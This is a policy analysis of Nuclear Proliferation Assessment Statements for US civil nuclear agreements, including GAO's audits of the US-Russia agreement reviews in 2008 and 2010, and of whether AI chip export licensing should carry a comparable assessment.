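# Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statements and a possible counterpart for AI chip exports

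## What the law requires for a nuclear agreement and for a chip export

The US State Department must write a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement (NPAS) for each civil nuclear cooperation agreement that the President sends to Congress. The statement analyses whether the agreement meets the conditions of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and has controls strong enough to keep American reactors, fuel and know-how out of weapons programmes. It is unclassified but has a classified annex. Congress introduced the requirement in 1978, four years after India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

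AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, also have both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export through licences and regulations, but neither comes with an assessment like the one State writes for a nuclear agreement. Whether the government should have to write one for the largest chip deals depends partly on how well the nuclear assessments have worked, and therefore on what the law requires of them.

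### What a 123 agreement permits

Civil nuclear cooperation agreements are known as 123 agreements, after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The United States needs one before it can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). The United States has concluded more than twenty, most for 30 years.

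A 123 agreement authorises nuclear trade but does not guarantee it. Each export of a reactor or fuel still needs its own licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear plants, and a buyer has to choose an American supplier. India's agreement took effect in December 2008, but no US company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons.

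Some nuclear trade does not require a 123 agreement. Under regulations called Part 810, the Energy Department can authorise American firms to share reactor designs, training and similar technology abroad. The Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, meaning ordinary industrial items that also have nuclear uses.

### The nine criteria

Section 123 sets nine conditions that an agreement must normally meet, including conditions on safeguards, enrichment and reprocessing. Safeguards are accounting and inspection measures, mostly run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors, and much higher for weapons. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing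 have civil uses but can also produce material for a bomb.

In plain words, and in the order in which they stand in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, the conditions are these:

1. Safeguards stay on everything supplied, and on nuclear material made with it, for as long as the partner holds it, even if the agreement itself has ended.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons keeps IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that owe nothing to the United States.
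3. The partner uses nothing supplied, and no nuclear material made with it, for a nuclear explosive, for research on one or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its goods back if a partner without nuclear weapons sets off a nuclear device, or ends or abrogates an IAEA safeguards agreement.
5. The partner passes nothing on to unauthorised people or to another country without American consent.
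6. The partner keeps the nuclear material physically secure.
7. The partner does not enrich or reprocess the material without prior American approval.
8. The partner stores plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 per cent only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.
9. If the partner uses sensitive American technology, such as enrichment know-how, to build a plant or make material of its own, the same conditions apply to the result.

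The conditions on IAEA safeguards over a country's whole nuclear programme and on the return of goods do not apply to the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. An agreement with Russia or China therefore has to meet fewer conditions than one with Saudi Arabia, even though Russia and China have weapons programmes that civil technology might help.

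Most of the nine criteria concern American goods and whatever the partner makes with them. Only the requirement for comprehensive IAEA safeguards covers the rest of the partner's programme. A country can satisfy all nine and still enrich its own uranium in its own plant. The criteria also do not require the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to sites a state has not declared. However, a 2019 law bars the President from submitting an NPAS for most new partners that lack an Additional Protocol unless he first sends Congress a report justifying the deal.

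The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements after finding that insisting on it would seriously damage US non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. Kerr and Nikitin count every agreement now in force as non-exempt. Congress passed a special statute in 2006 for India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

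### The two tasks of the statement

The Secretary of State must give the President an unclassified NPAS that analyses whether the text of the agreement is consistent with all the requirements of the Act, with specific attention to each of the nine criteria. The NPAS must also address whether the safeguards, other controls and peaceful-use assurances in the agreement are adequate "to ensure that any assistance furnished thereunder will not be used" for a military or nuclear explosive purpose.

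Checking the text and judging adequacy are very different tasks. A competent lawyer can do most of the text check in an afternoon by comparing the agreement with the law's requirements, such as whether it has a clause on physical security. Judging adequacy requires a forecast, which depends on what the partner wants, what its laws and inspectors can do, whom it trades with, and how soon the United States would notice if something went missing. The law also sets a high standard, because it uses the word "ensure" and covers "any" military purpose as well as bombs.

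Section 123 prescribes no method for the second task. State does not have to attach probabilities to its judgement, compare the deal with what other suppliers would offer, or record another department's disagreement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020) that an NPAS usually gives an overview of the partner's nuclear energy programme and infrastructure, its non-proliferation policies and its relations with countries of proliferation concern. This coverage is customary rather than required, so a less detailed NPAS could still comply.

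Under a companion provision, 42 U.S.C. 2160a, no court or regulatory body can compel the writing of an NPAS or review whether it is adequate. Congress has the only practical means of enforcement, because its main review period cannot begin until it receives the NPAS and its annexes. This gives an administration a strong reason to produce the document but a much weaker reason to produce a good one.

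### From negotiation to Congress

The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical assistance from the Energy Department, which can hold up the text by withholding its concurrence. Since 2008 the President has also had to keep the foreign affairs committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed" during negotiations.

State then drafts the NPAS and its annex. GAO's *2010 Resubmission of the U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2010) describes this process in practice. State circulates the drafts, obtains Energy's concurrence, and consults the NRC and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI sends the drafts to the US intelligence agencies and combines their comments into a single reply.

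The law gives ODNI only a consultative role in the annex. State must prepare it "in consultation with" the head of US intelligence, a weaker requirement than the "concurrence" it needs from Energy for the agreement itself. The Defense Department has an even weaker role. State customarily sends it the drafts, but its only duty under section 123 comes later, when it must promptly give its views on whether the agreement's controls are an adequate framework if either foreign affairs committee asks. State, Energy and the NRC have the same duty.

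The Secretaries of State and Energy jointly submit the package to the President, with their own views and those of the NRC. The NRC's commissioners vote on the agreement, and their views generally reach the President in a separate letter.

The President must also determine in writing that carrying out the agreement will benefit the country's defence and security and will not expose them to "unreasonable risk". Under section 123, this determination is separate from the NPAS, although the Arms Control Association describes it as part of the NPAS. The White House message that sent Congress the agreement with the United Kingdom also lists the two as separate enclosures. The Secretary of State analyses compliance and controls in the NPAS, while the President weighs the agreement as a whole, including diplomatic and commercial gains that fall outside the Secretary's two tasks. Nothing in section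 123 requires the President to follow the NPAS if its conclusions are unfavourable.

Congress then reviews the agreement in two periods. The President must first consult the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee for at least 30 days of continuous session. The agreement then goes before the full Congress for another 60 days if it covers nuclear material or any reactor above five thermal megawatts, the size of a small research reactor. Kerr and Nikitin write that, in practice, Presidents send everything at the start and the two periods run consecutively, for a total of 90 days.

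A "continuous session" includes weekends and excludes only days when a chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution, which is a measure passed by both chambers. Days when most members are at home can therefore still count. If Congress adjourns its final session before the period ends, the count restarts from zero when Congress reconvenes.

During the 60 days, both committees must hold hearings and recommend approval or disapproval. A joint resolution goes before each chamber automatically, and if a committee has not reported it within 45 days, the resolution moves forward anyway. These procedures make it easy to get a vote, but blocking an agreement is harder. A non-exempt agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a law against it, and the President who has just approved the agreement can veto that law. Opponents therefore need two-thirds of both chambers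 to override a veto.

An NPAS is thus unlikely to stop an agreement by itself. It can still supply facts for hearings and put State's reasoning in writing for critics to check. It may also make negotiators more careful, because they know their own department will have to account for each clause. This effect is plausible but hard to observe, since the final text doesn't show which concessions State declined to make.

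### What the public can read

Section 123 requires the statement to be unclassified and to go to the two committees. It does not separately require publication, but outsiders do obtain the papers. The administration sent its agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress on 24 August 2026, and by 1 September the Arms Control Association had published an analysis based on the agreement, a related safeguards agreement, the unclassified NPAS and the joint memorandum from the Secretaries of State and Energy. The package also included the NRC's letter.

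Members of Congress also receive the classified annex, which summarises relevant intelligence. Since 2012 they have been entitled to a separate intelligence addendum on the partner's nuclear export controls. For Russia in 2010, according to GAO, State wrote two annexes on different topics, one at the secret level and one at a higher level reserved for intelligence sources and methods. The Saudi case also included two confidential side letters on how the governments would carry out the agreement.

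The division makes sense, since an assessment that relied on intercepted messages could hardly be published in full, but the public half may be the less informative one. Readers outside Congress see State's conclusion that the controls are adequate and the open evidence for it, but they cannot tell whether the annex supports or complicates that conclusion.

### How the requirement changed after 1978

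Congress created the NPAS in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which also added most of the nine criteria. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was separate from the State Department, wrote the statements at that time. The amendment history in the U.S. Code section *Cooperation with other nations* shows that the statement originally had to address only the adequacy of the controls. Congress added the check against each criterion and the 30 days of consultation in 1985.

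The same 1985 law made it harder for Congress to block an agreement. Until then, Congress could do so by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court had ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without submitting the measure to the president, so the new law required a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

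The larger change for the NPAS came in 1998, when Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and moved its work into State. Before that, State negotiated an agreement and the agency's director wrote the assessment. Since then the Secretary of State has done both. The earlier arrangement had people whose job was arms control, and who had not made the deal, write the assessment. It did not guarantee candour, because the agency also answered to the President and was consulted in the negotiations. The same law added the classified annex, which brought intelligence into the process. The text still names the Director of Central Intelligence as the official to consult, but a 2004 law transferred that role to the Director of National Intelligence.

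### Decisions under an agreement already in force

Section 123 does not require State to revisit its assessment while an agreement is in force, so the assessment can be decades old before the agreement ends. The 30-year agreement with China, for example, took effect in October 2015 and runs to 2045. Section 131 of the Act (42 U.S.C. 2160) does provide for new statements on some particular decisions.

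That section covers "subsequent arrangements", the approvals the government gives and the contracts it signs once cooperation is under way. They include supply contracts, permission to send American material on to a third country, and arrangements for storing used fuel and for physical security. The first, in 1978, allowed Japan to ship used fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. The Energy Department makes these decisions with the State Department's agreement, after consulting the NRC and the Defense Department. It must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with a finding that the arrangement will not harm the common defence and security, and then wait at least 15 days before the arrangement takes effect.

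An NPAS is required if State, Energy, Defense or the NRC thinks the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation." State then has 60 days to write it, and Energy may not enter into the arrangement in the meantime. The President can waive the deadline, but must tell the two committees and explain why. This NPAS only has to assess adequacy, because the check against the nine criteria applies to the agreement itself. The classified annex requirement also applies.

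Until 1998, only the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could trigger a statement, and he could choose whether to prepare one if he saw a significant risk. Now any one department with concerns, or the NRC, can require State to write one even if State sees no need. No other part of the scheme lets an agency other than State force an assessment, and this one covers risky decisions case by case rather than every transaction.

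### How the United States licenses AI chips

An AI chip is an integrated circuit that performs very many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. Data centres link thousands of these chips. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. When the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its controls in January 2025, it said it was protecting national security and foreign policy interests, and that it wanted to regulate large clusters of chips and the most advanced AI models.

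The regulations define a controlled chip by its performance. The main measure, total processing performance, is roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. Another is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of the chip's memory. A BIS rule in the Federal Register of 15 January 2026 used limits of 21,000 for total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth to define a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into a server. BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that its current guidance covers both the most powerful chips and other products that contain them.

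A BIS licence permits an exporter to send particular goods to a particular recipient. The exporter applies, and BIS can refuse, approve or approve with conditions. For AI chips, the regulations, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, have a section on the purchase orders that must be submitted with the application. The rules contain both a licence requirement, which determines who has to apply, and a licensing policy, which determines how BIS will review applications, for example with a presumption of denial or case by case. A government can open a market by changing either one, though news reports often confuse them.

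Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026) and includes China (Holland & Knight, 2026). Group D:4 covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and D:1 covers those that raise broader national security concerns. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, the licence requirement remained in effect for destinations in all three groups under BIS's February 2025 correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

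Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has also needed a licence to supply chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the chips are going. A data centre in Japan with a Chinese parent company therefore falls under different rules from a locally owned one.

BIS does not currently enforce all of its written rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to all countries. Four months later BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule. It stopped enforcing the new requirements but left their text in the regulations. This left exporters unsure whether the older ownership rule, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to a different section, still applied. A year later, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement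 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the ownership rule still applies everywhere and that the rest of the worldwide requirement remains unenforced.

No statement comparable to an NPAS accompanied any of these steps, and none accompanies an individual licence. BIS does give reasons when it issues a formal rule. The January 2026 Federal Register notice, which opened a case-by-case route for some chips to China, describes its conditions as intended to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. An NPAS would also have to assess whether the conditions were adequate for that purpose, and include an annex setting out what the intelligence agencies know about the recipients.

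The Commerce Department licenses exports of both AI chips and nuclear dual-use goods, and neither requires a 123 agreement. The NRC can license a reactor export only after the United States has made an agreement with the buyer's government, which the State Department has assessed and Congress has had 90 days to block. A chip export needs only a licence, unless a rule lets the exporter ship without one.

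## Russia, 2008 and 2010: what auditors found in two reviews of one agreement

The public can rarely see how the State Department prepares an NPAS, because State and the other agencies exchange classified drafts. The 123 agreement with Russia is an exception because GAO audited the preparation of its assessment twice, after President George W. Bush sent the agreement to Congress in May 2008 and after President Barack Obama sent it again in May 2010. GAO's auditors read the classified annexes as well as the unclassified statement. They found that several reviewing agencies had too little time, worked from unfinished drafts or did not see the final text until Congress had it.

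### What State had to assess

The agreement would run for 30 years and allow American companies to supply Russia with reactors, components, nuclear material and technology for nuclear research and power generation, according to the White House's *Message to the Congress of the United States* (2008). Transfers of sensitive nuclear technology would require amending the agreement. The agreement would not allow transfers of "Restricted Data", the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons and how to make the material for them.

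Russia was a difficult partner to assess. Because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, its "voluntary offer" agreement with the IAEA lets inspectors apply safeguards only at peaceful facilities on a list that Russia provides. The State Department therefore had less inspection evidence than it would for a country without nuclear weapons, and its assessment depended more on Russia's own record.

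According to GAO's first audit, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Agreement* (2009), members of Congress were concerned about Russia's status as a weapons state, the size of its nuclear complex and its past proliferation problems, including weaknesses in its export controls. Bush's message referred Congress to the NPAS and its classified annex for a fuller account of Russia's export practices. Much of what members wanted to know was therefore probably in the annex, and most of the problems GAO found were in how State had prepared it.

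### The intelligence agencies' review in 2008

State's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation released a first draft of the annex for intelligence review on 31 January 2008. The draft went through State's intelligence bureau and ODNI's legislative affairs office, the route State had used for earlier agreements. It reached the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, on 5 February. State wanted comments by 15 February, and by then ODNI had to send the draft to five intelligence agencies, collect their comments and combine them.

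ODNI officials told GAO that this gave them less than ten working days. They also said State had not sourced the draft well, so the agencies needed longer to verify some points. Most of the agencies' comments were technical. According to ODNI, they had no time for more substantive analysis, such as of whether the annex should have covered other issues.

State replied that the comments did not arrive until 4 March and that nobody had asked for an extension. The agencies had taken four weeks. This weakens ODNI's complaint, although analysts who expect to have nine days may plan a nine-day review even if they finish late. State also said it first heard of the sourcing problem from GAO's auditors, while ODNI said it had raised the problem when it sent its comments on 4 March.

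They could disagree on such a basic fact partly because the analysts and the drafters never spoke. ODNI officials communicated with the drafting bureau only through their legislative affairs office, and they knew little about how State wrote the annex or what it did with their comments. They could not check the final annex either, because State did not give it to the intelligence agencies until after it had gone to Congress.

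State maintained that it had met its duty to consult the intelligence agencies on the annex. It had sent a draft and received comments, and the agencies had looked at a later version to check that State was handling the classified information properly. ODNI officials told GAO that the law was vague and that no guidelines set out how much consultation it required. A single exchange of documents through a liaison office may well satisfy the law, but it gives analysts little chance to influence the assessment.

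### A vote on the wrong version

The NRC received the unclassified NPAS on 16 January 2008 but did not receive a draft of the annex until 19 March. State sent the annex to different agencies at different times while officials validated security clearances. NRC staff returned comments two days after receiving the draft. On 8 April State sent an updated copy and asked for any further comments by 17 April.

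On 29 April the commissioners voted unanimously to recommend that the President approve the agreement. The package sent to the White House (2008) includes a letter from the NRC's chairman to the President, dated 30 April. Bush made his determination on 5 May, and the two governments signed the agreement in Moscow on 6 May. Congress received it a week later.

The commissioners had not seen the final annex when they voted. The copy sent on 8 April was not marked "draft", and they and their staff thought it was final. State told the NRC after the vote that it was not. According to State, the NRC did not ask for an updated version until 29 July. The NRC received the final text on 31 July, three months after the vote.

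GAO compared the two versions and found that the differences were "not merely editorial in nature." State had updated some points with new information, added significant amounts of text and substantive information elsewhere, and deleted some material. Because both versions are secret, the public doesn't know whether the changes made Russia look more or less trustworthy.

State accepted responsibility for the missing label but said that the NRC should have checked that it had the latest text before voting. This is reasonable, since a request for comments suggests that a document may still change. State also said that none of the changes would have fundamentally altered the outcome of the vote. The commissioners decided not to vote again. One told GAO that the changes would not have altered his vote, but that he was concerned about the integrity of the process.

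The mistake therefore probably did not change the recommendation, but it made the recommendation less useful as a check. The commissioners customarily consider the NPAS and annex when they give their views on an agreement, so a President who reads that the NRC has unanimously recommended approval would reasonably assume that its members had seen the same papers he had.

The NRC also learned of sensitive proliferation issues from reviewing the annex. Its officials told GAO that they had not known about these issues and thought someone should have told them earlier. They were concerned because the NRC would later have to decide on individual export licences for Russia. Their complaint was about poor information-sharing, but it is also good evidence that the annex contained significant intelligence. Preparing the annex had brought that intelligence to an agency that needed it.

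### The congressional calendar and the war in Georgia

State officials told GAO that they had given the NRC a draft because of the congressional calendar. The agreement needed 90 days of continuous session to take effect, and the administration wanted to complete them before the 110th Congress adjourned for the last time. It expected Congress to finish earlier than usual because of the November elections. If Congress adjourned before the 90 days had passed, the count would restart under a new President.

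The administration cut short the review of the annex to meet a deadline that it was perhaps already likely to miss. According to a Congressional Research Service calculation, which GAO cites but did not check, the expected adjournment date of 26 September would have been only the 77th day. The agreement could have reached its 90th day only if Congress had adjourned later, returned after the election or held brief formal sessions instead of taking recesses.

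Russia's war with Georgia in August then ended the attempt. On 8 September, Bush told Congress in a second White House *Message to the Congress of the United States* (2008) that his determination on the agreement was no longer effective, citing Russian actions "incompatible with peaceful relations" with Georgia. The agreement could not take effect without that determination, so Congress stopped considering it.

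Bush withdrew only his own determination, without saying that the safeguards had become inadequate or that State had reached the wrong conclusion in the NPAS. Although the war had little bearing on whether Russia would keep American nuclear material in peaceful use, it greatly affected whether the United States wanted to reward Russia with a nuclear agreement. An NPAS does not address that second question, so even an excellent one would not have settled whether to go ahead in September 2008.

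### GAO's first recommendations

Four senior members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked for the audit, which GAO completed in June 2009. State and NRC officials told the auditors that there were no formal procedures for consulting on these papers, partly because the government rarely negotiated new 123 agreements. Most of the earlier agreements had not been controversial.

GAO made three recommendations to the Secretary of State, who would carry them out with the other agencies:

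- clarify how each agency would carry out its role in reviewing the agreement, the NPAS and the annex;
- write procedures for preparing and sending these papers, and let the intelligence agencies review the final annex before Congress receives it;
- give the NRC enough time and the final version of every document before its commissioners vote.

State had no objection, but it did not accept that the problems had kept it from doing its job. It said it had followed a fairly standard process and had not known that the NRC or the intelligence agencies had concerns. It promised to discuss roles with the other agencies and then to "consider" more formal procedures. State also pointed out that the administration as a whole, not the department, decides when an agreement goes to Congress. The department therefore cannot guarantee reviewers a month if the White House wants the papers sooner.

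ODNI neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It replied only with corrections, including the date it had returned its comments and its statement that it had told State about the sourcing.

### The second submission

Obama sent the agreement back to Congress on 10 May 2010. In the White House's *Message from the President Regarding a Peaceful Nuclear Agreement with Russia*, he wrote that he had reviewed the situation, the NPAS and its classified annex. He concluded that Georgia was no longer an obstacle and that Russia was cooperating enough on Iran to justify resubmission. He also cited the New START treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, which the two countries had signed that April, and a plan for each to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium.

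Some members of Congress objected to Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran, and opponents of the agreement introduced a resolution of disapproval in the House, according to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear security. Congress did not block the agreement, which had entered into force by 11 January 2011. The Congressional Research Service (2011) reported that US officials at the ceremony emphasised the agreement's benefits for preventing nuclear terrorism and for non-proliferation.

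State had begun circulating the papers for review in early April 2010. Of the two classified annexes, the secret one was new and the top-secret one updated the annex from 2008. Ten months after GAO's report, State still had no written procedures. Its officials told GAO they had been addressing more pressing issues.

#### The Defense Department's review

GAO had not examined the Defense Department's role in 2008 because nobody had told the auditors that it had one. In 2010 Defense had the most serious complaints. State sent it the papers on Friday, 9 April and asked for comments by 20 April. But on the morning of 16 April, State emailed to ask for comments by 2 p.m. that day, and said it would assume Defense approved if it heard nothing within 24 hours.

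The change cut the review to 8 days, including a weekend. Defense normally sends such papers to several of its own offices and commands. For this agreement it wanted the views of US European Command, which covered Russia, but the command could not respond in time. Officials from the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff, also called Defense to urge it to finish quickly.

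Defense officials told GAO that the drafts contained blank spaces, placeholder text and highlighted passages, with no explanation of what was missing or how State would complete them. State disagreed about the highlighting, saying its covering email had explained that the highlights in the top-secret annex marked changes from the 2008 version. That explanation does not account for the blank spaces.

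Defense nevertheless concurred with the findings of the NPAS and its annexes and cleared the documents. Its officials considered their own review incomplete and the process too lax for such an important agreement. They believed the administration had already decided to go ahead.

They were probably right. The two governments had signed the agreement two years earlier, and changing it would have required new negotiations with Russia. A reviewer who found a problem could still have asked State to correct the NPAS or advised the President not to resubmit the agreement, but either would have been a large step for officials who had a few hours' notice and were getting calls from the National Security Council.

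#### The secret annex that one office did not read

ODNI sent the unclassified NPAS and both annexes to six intelligence offices and told them to comment on all three documents. The six were the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the intelligence offices of State and Energy. Officials from Energy's intelligence office confirmed this instruction to GAO but said they had not reviewed the secret annex. They typically reviewed only top-secret documents and believed the two annexes contained similar information. GAO read both annexes and found that they covered different topics.

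ODNI later disputed this finding, saying Energy's analysts had told it they focused on the top-secret annex but also checked the secret one for accuracy and completeness. GAO kept the finding because officials from Energy's intelligence office had said several times at a meeting on 26 July that their job was to review only the top-secret annex. GAO reported no similar lapse at the other five offices, so most of the intelligence agencies probably did read the secret annex. But Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so its intelligence office's review was important.

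In 2010, State gave the intelligence agencies one week, less than the time ODNI had complained about in 2008. This time ODNI called the deadline reasonable, saying that the agencies had done most of their analysis in 2008 and that the top-secret annex had changed little since then. GAO compared the two versions of the annex and agreed that it had changed little. But ODNI had said in the first audit that the 2008 deadline left no time for substantive analysis, so the 2010 review relied on earlier work that ODNI itself had considered limited. The separate annex classified as secret was new, and the agencies had no earlier review of it to rely on.

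The intelligence agencies again did not see the final NPAS and annexes before Congress did. GAO wrote that it was unclear whether the documents adequately reflected the agencies' views.

#### What improved

The NRC had a much better experience in 2010, largely because it had made changes of its own. After 2008 it asked State for at least two weeks to review any proposed agreement, and State gave it that time. It also wrote its own procedures in consultation with State. These require the NRC's Office of International Programs to analyse the agreement and its accompanying papers before the commissioners vote, with help from five other NRC offices. The office must also confirm with State that the NRC has the same versions that the President will receive.

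State clearly marked its drafts this time and sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the final versions before the vote. The NRC (2010) wrote to Obama on 22 April that it had reviewed the revised assessments and that the agreement contained the provisions required by law. It advised him to make the determination.

The Energy Department also reported having enough time. Its officials had started working with State on the NPAS about three weeks before State formally requested the Secretary of Energy's concurrence. The Secretary concurred by the requested date, 23 April. Energy had more bargaining power than Defense, since State cannot submit an agreement without Energy's concurrence.

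### Time, depth and accuracy

GAO had good evidence about timing from documents, emails and interviews, and the agencies eventually agreed on most of the dates. Whether the agencies had enough time is more subjective. When GAO asked officials, they said it depended on how many offices they had to consult and how well they knew the material. This helps explain why ODNI complained about ten days for a new document but accepted a week for a familiar one.

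There is less evidence about the depth of the reviews, but it is more troubling. In 2008 the intelligence agencies checked what State had written but not whether it had left anything out. In 2010 European Command did not comment, and one office apparently ignored an entire annex. A longer deadline would have helped European Command, but it would not have improved the sourcing of the 2008 annex or corrected the Energy office's mistaken belief about which documents it had to read. Those problems called for better drafting and clearer assignments.

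In both audits, GAO assessed how the government had researched, written and approved the papers, not whether the judgements in the annexes were right. It did not test whether Russia's export controls were adequate, whether State had drawn the right conclusions from the intelligence or whether a fuller review would have changed those conclusions. State could have reached sound conclusions despite a hurried process, and more care would not have guaranteed a good forecast.

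GAO also did not report that any agency had opposed the agreement. The NRC voted for it unanimously in 2008 and recommended it again in 2010, and both Energy and Defense concurred in 2010. The audits show that the agencies had limited opportunities to find reasons to object, not that State suppressed dissent. Their support is therefore weaker evidence that the assessment was sound.

### The second recommendations and State's procedures

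State produced written procedures while GAO was conducting its second audit. On 24 June 2010, State officials told the auditors the department had none. A month later it had a draft, which Energy, Defense and the NRC approved. On 18 August, more than three months after Obama had resubmitted the agreement, State gave GAO the final version.

The procedures list the steps agencies take to prepare, review and send a 123 agreement and its accompanying papers. They name the offices in each agency that receive the documents and set an expected review time of three to four weeks. After the comments arrive, State sends the papers to the Secretary of Energy for formal concurrence.

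The time limit does not apply when the National Security Council sets a specific deadline. This is a large exception, because the Council's wish to move quickly was one reason Defense had run out of time. State could hardly have promised more, since it had already told GAO that it does not control the administration's timetable. But reviewers are most likely to get less than the full three to four weeks on agreements that the White House badly wants.

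GAO identified two other gaps in State's procedures. First, Defense had asked for a way to resolve disagreements between agencies, but State did not include one and wrote the procedures as if everyone would agree with the analysis in the NPAS and annexes. Second, the procedures leave the role of the intelligence agencies unclear. They call for consultation with ODNI to ensure that the papers are accurate and complete, but do not explain how or how often. They list Energy's intelligence office as a reviewer without stating what it must review, even though this had just caused confusion. GAO had recommended in 2009 that intelligence agencies see the final annex before it goes to Congress, but the procedures do not let them. State never gave ODNI the chance to review or approve the procedures.

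GAO's second report, in September 2010, made three new recommendations. It asked State to make sure every reviewing agency, including Defense, had enough time, and to add a way to consider conflicting views before the papers reach the President. It also asked State to clarify the intelligence agencies' role and to let them review the final papers, unless they decided they did not need to.

State neither agreed nor disagreed. It pointed out that Defense had concurred in the findings, and said Defense had never told State that it wanted a way to resolve conflicts. State also argued that it had no authority over how other agencies communicate internally, and that the lack of written procedures had not caused any of the problems in the 2010 review.

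State was partly right, because ODNI had told Energy's intelligence office to read all three documents and more instructions from State might not have helped. But the NRC's experience counts against State's argument. The NRC and State both said the NRC's new procedures were partly why they cooperated better in 2010, while Defense, which had no such procedures, fared badly. The NRC's success does not prove that procedures would have protected Defense from a White House deadline, but procedures could at least have required State to send Defense finished documents.

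ODNI disagreed with GAO more directly. It objected to State taking the lead in clarifying the intelligence agencies' role, and said that ODNI should define and coordinate that role itself, without new procedures. It also said that the agencies did not need to see the final papers before they went to the President and Congress. This is hard to reconcile with the first audit, in which ODNI officials told GAO that State had sent the agreement to the President without giving them the final annex, so they could not make sure that it reflected their views.

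GAO replied that it had always intended State to work with ODNI and that checking the final text would not be onerous. The disagreement suggests that the agencies may have preferred an informal process. With a right to review the final annex, ODNI would also share responsibility for it, though neither GAO nor ODNI gave this as a reason for the objection.

State never added a way to handle conflicting views. In August 2014 it told GAO that its existing procedures were sufficient, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented. GAO closed the recommendation on adequate time as implemented, based partly on State's next two agreements, with Vietnam and the IAEA. The evidence from Defense was weak because its officials reported no problems with either agreement but had no data on whether they had been given enough time.

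### The intelligence addendum

Congress responded by giving the intelligence agencies their own document to write. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (2011) cited GAO's findings on short deadlines, missing guidance and uncertainty about whether State had incorporated the agencies' comments. The committee proposed that the Secretary of State and the Director of National Intelligence jointly provide the NPAS to the President. State would write the two existing parts, on legal compliance and the adequacy of controls, and the Director would add a third on the partner's nuclear export controls.

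That part would have been unclassified, like the rest of the NPAS. By December 2011 the Senate had changed the plan so that State remained the sole author of the NPAS and the Director would send a separate addendum. An explanation in the Congressional Record (2011) describes section 305 of the bill as a modified version intended to clarify the role of the Director and the intelligence agencies, but gives no reason for the change.

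The U.S. Congress (2012) enacted this version on 3 January 2012. The Director must consult the relevant intelligence agencies and the Secretary of State, then provide a "comprehensive analysis" of the partner's nuclear export control system. The addendum must cover the partner's dealings with other countries of proliferation concern and any actual or suspected transfers of nuclear, dual-use or missile-related items to those countries. It goes to the President, the intelligence committees of both chambers and the two foreign affairs committees.

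The Director writes the addendum and State advises, the reverse of their roles in the classified annex. If the intelligence agencies think State has understated a partner's dealings with Iran, for example, they can now give Congress their own account. Members can compare the two analyses, so a weak paragraph in the annex does less damage.

However, the addendum covers only part of what an NPAS must assess. It addresses what a partner might pass on to others, which was a central concern with Russia. It need not cover whether the partner would use American technology in its own weapons programme, whether inspectors would notice, or whether the agreement meets the nine criteria. It also does not let the intelligence agencies check how State has summarised their work in the annex.

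Section 305 sets no deadline for the addendum and does not require the Director to publish it or produce an unclassified version. The addendum requirement is in the National Security Act rather than in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and it does not make the 90-day review period depend on the addendum's arrival.

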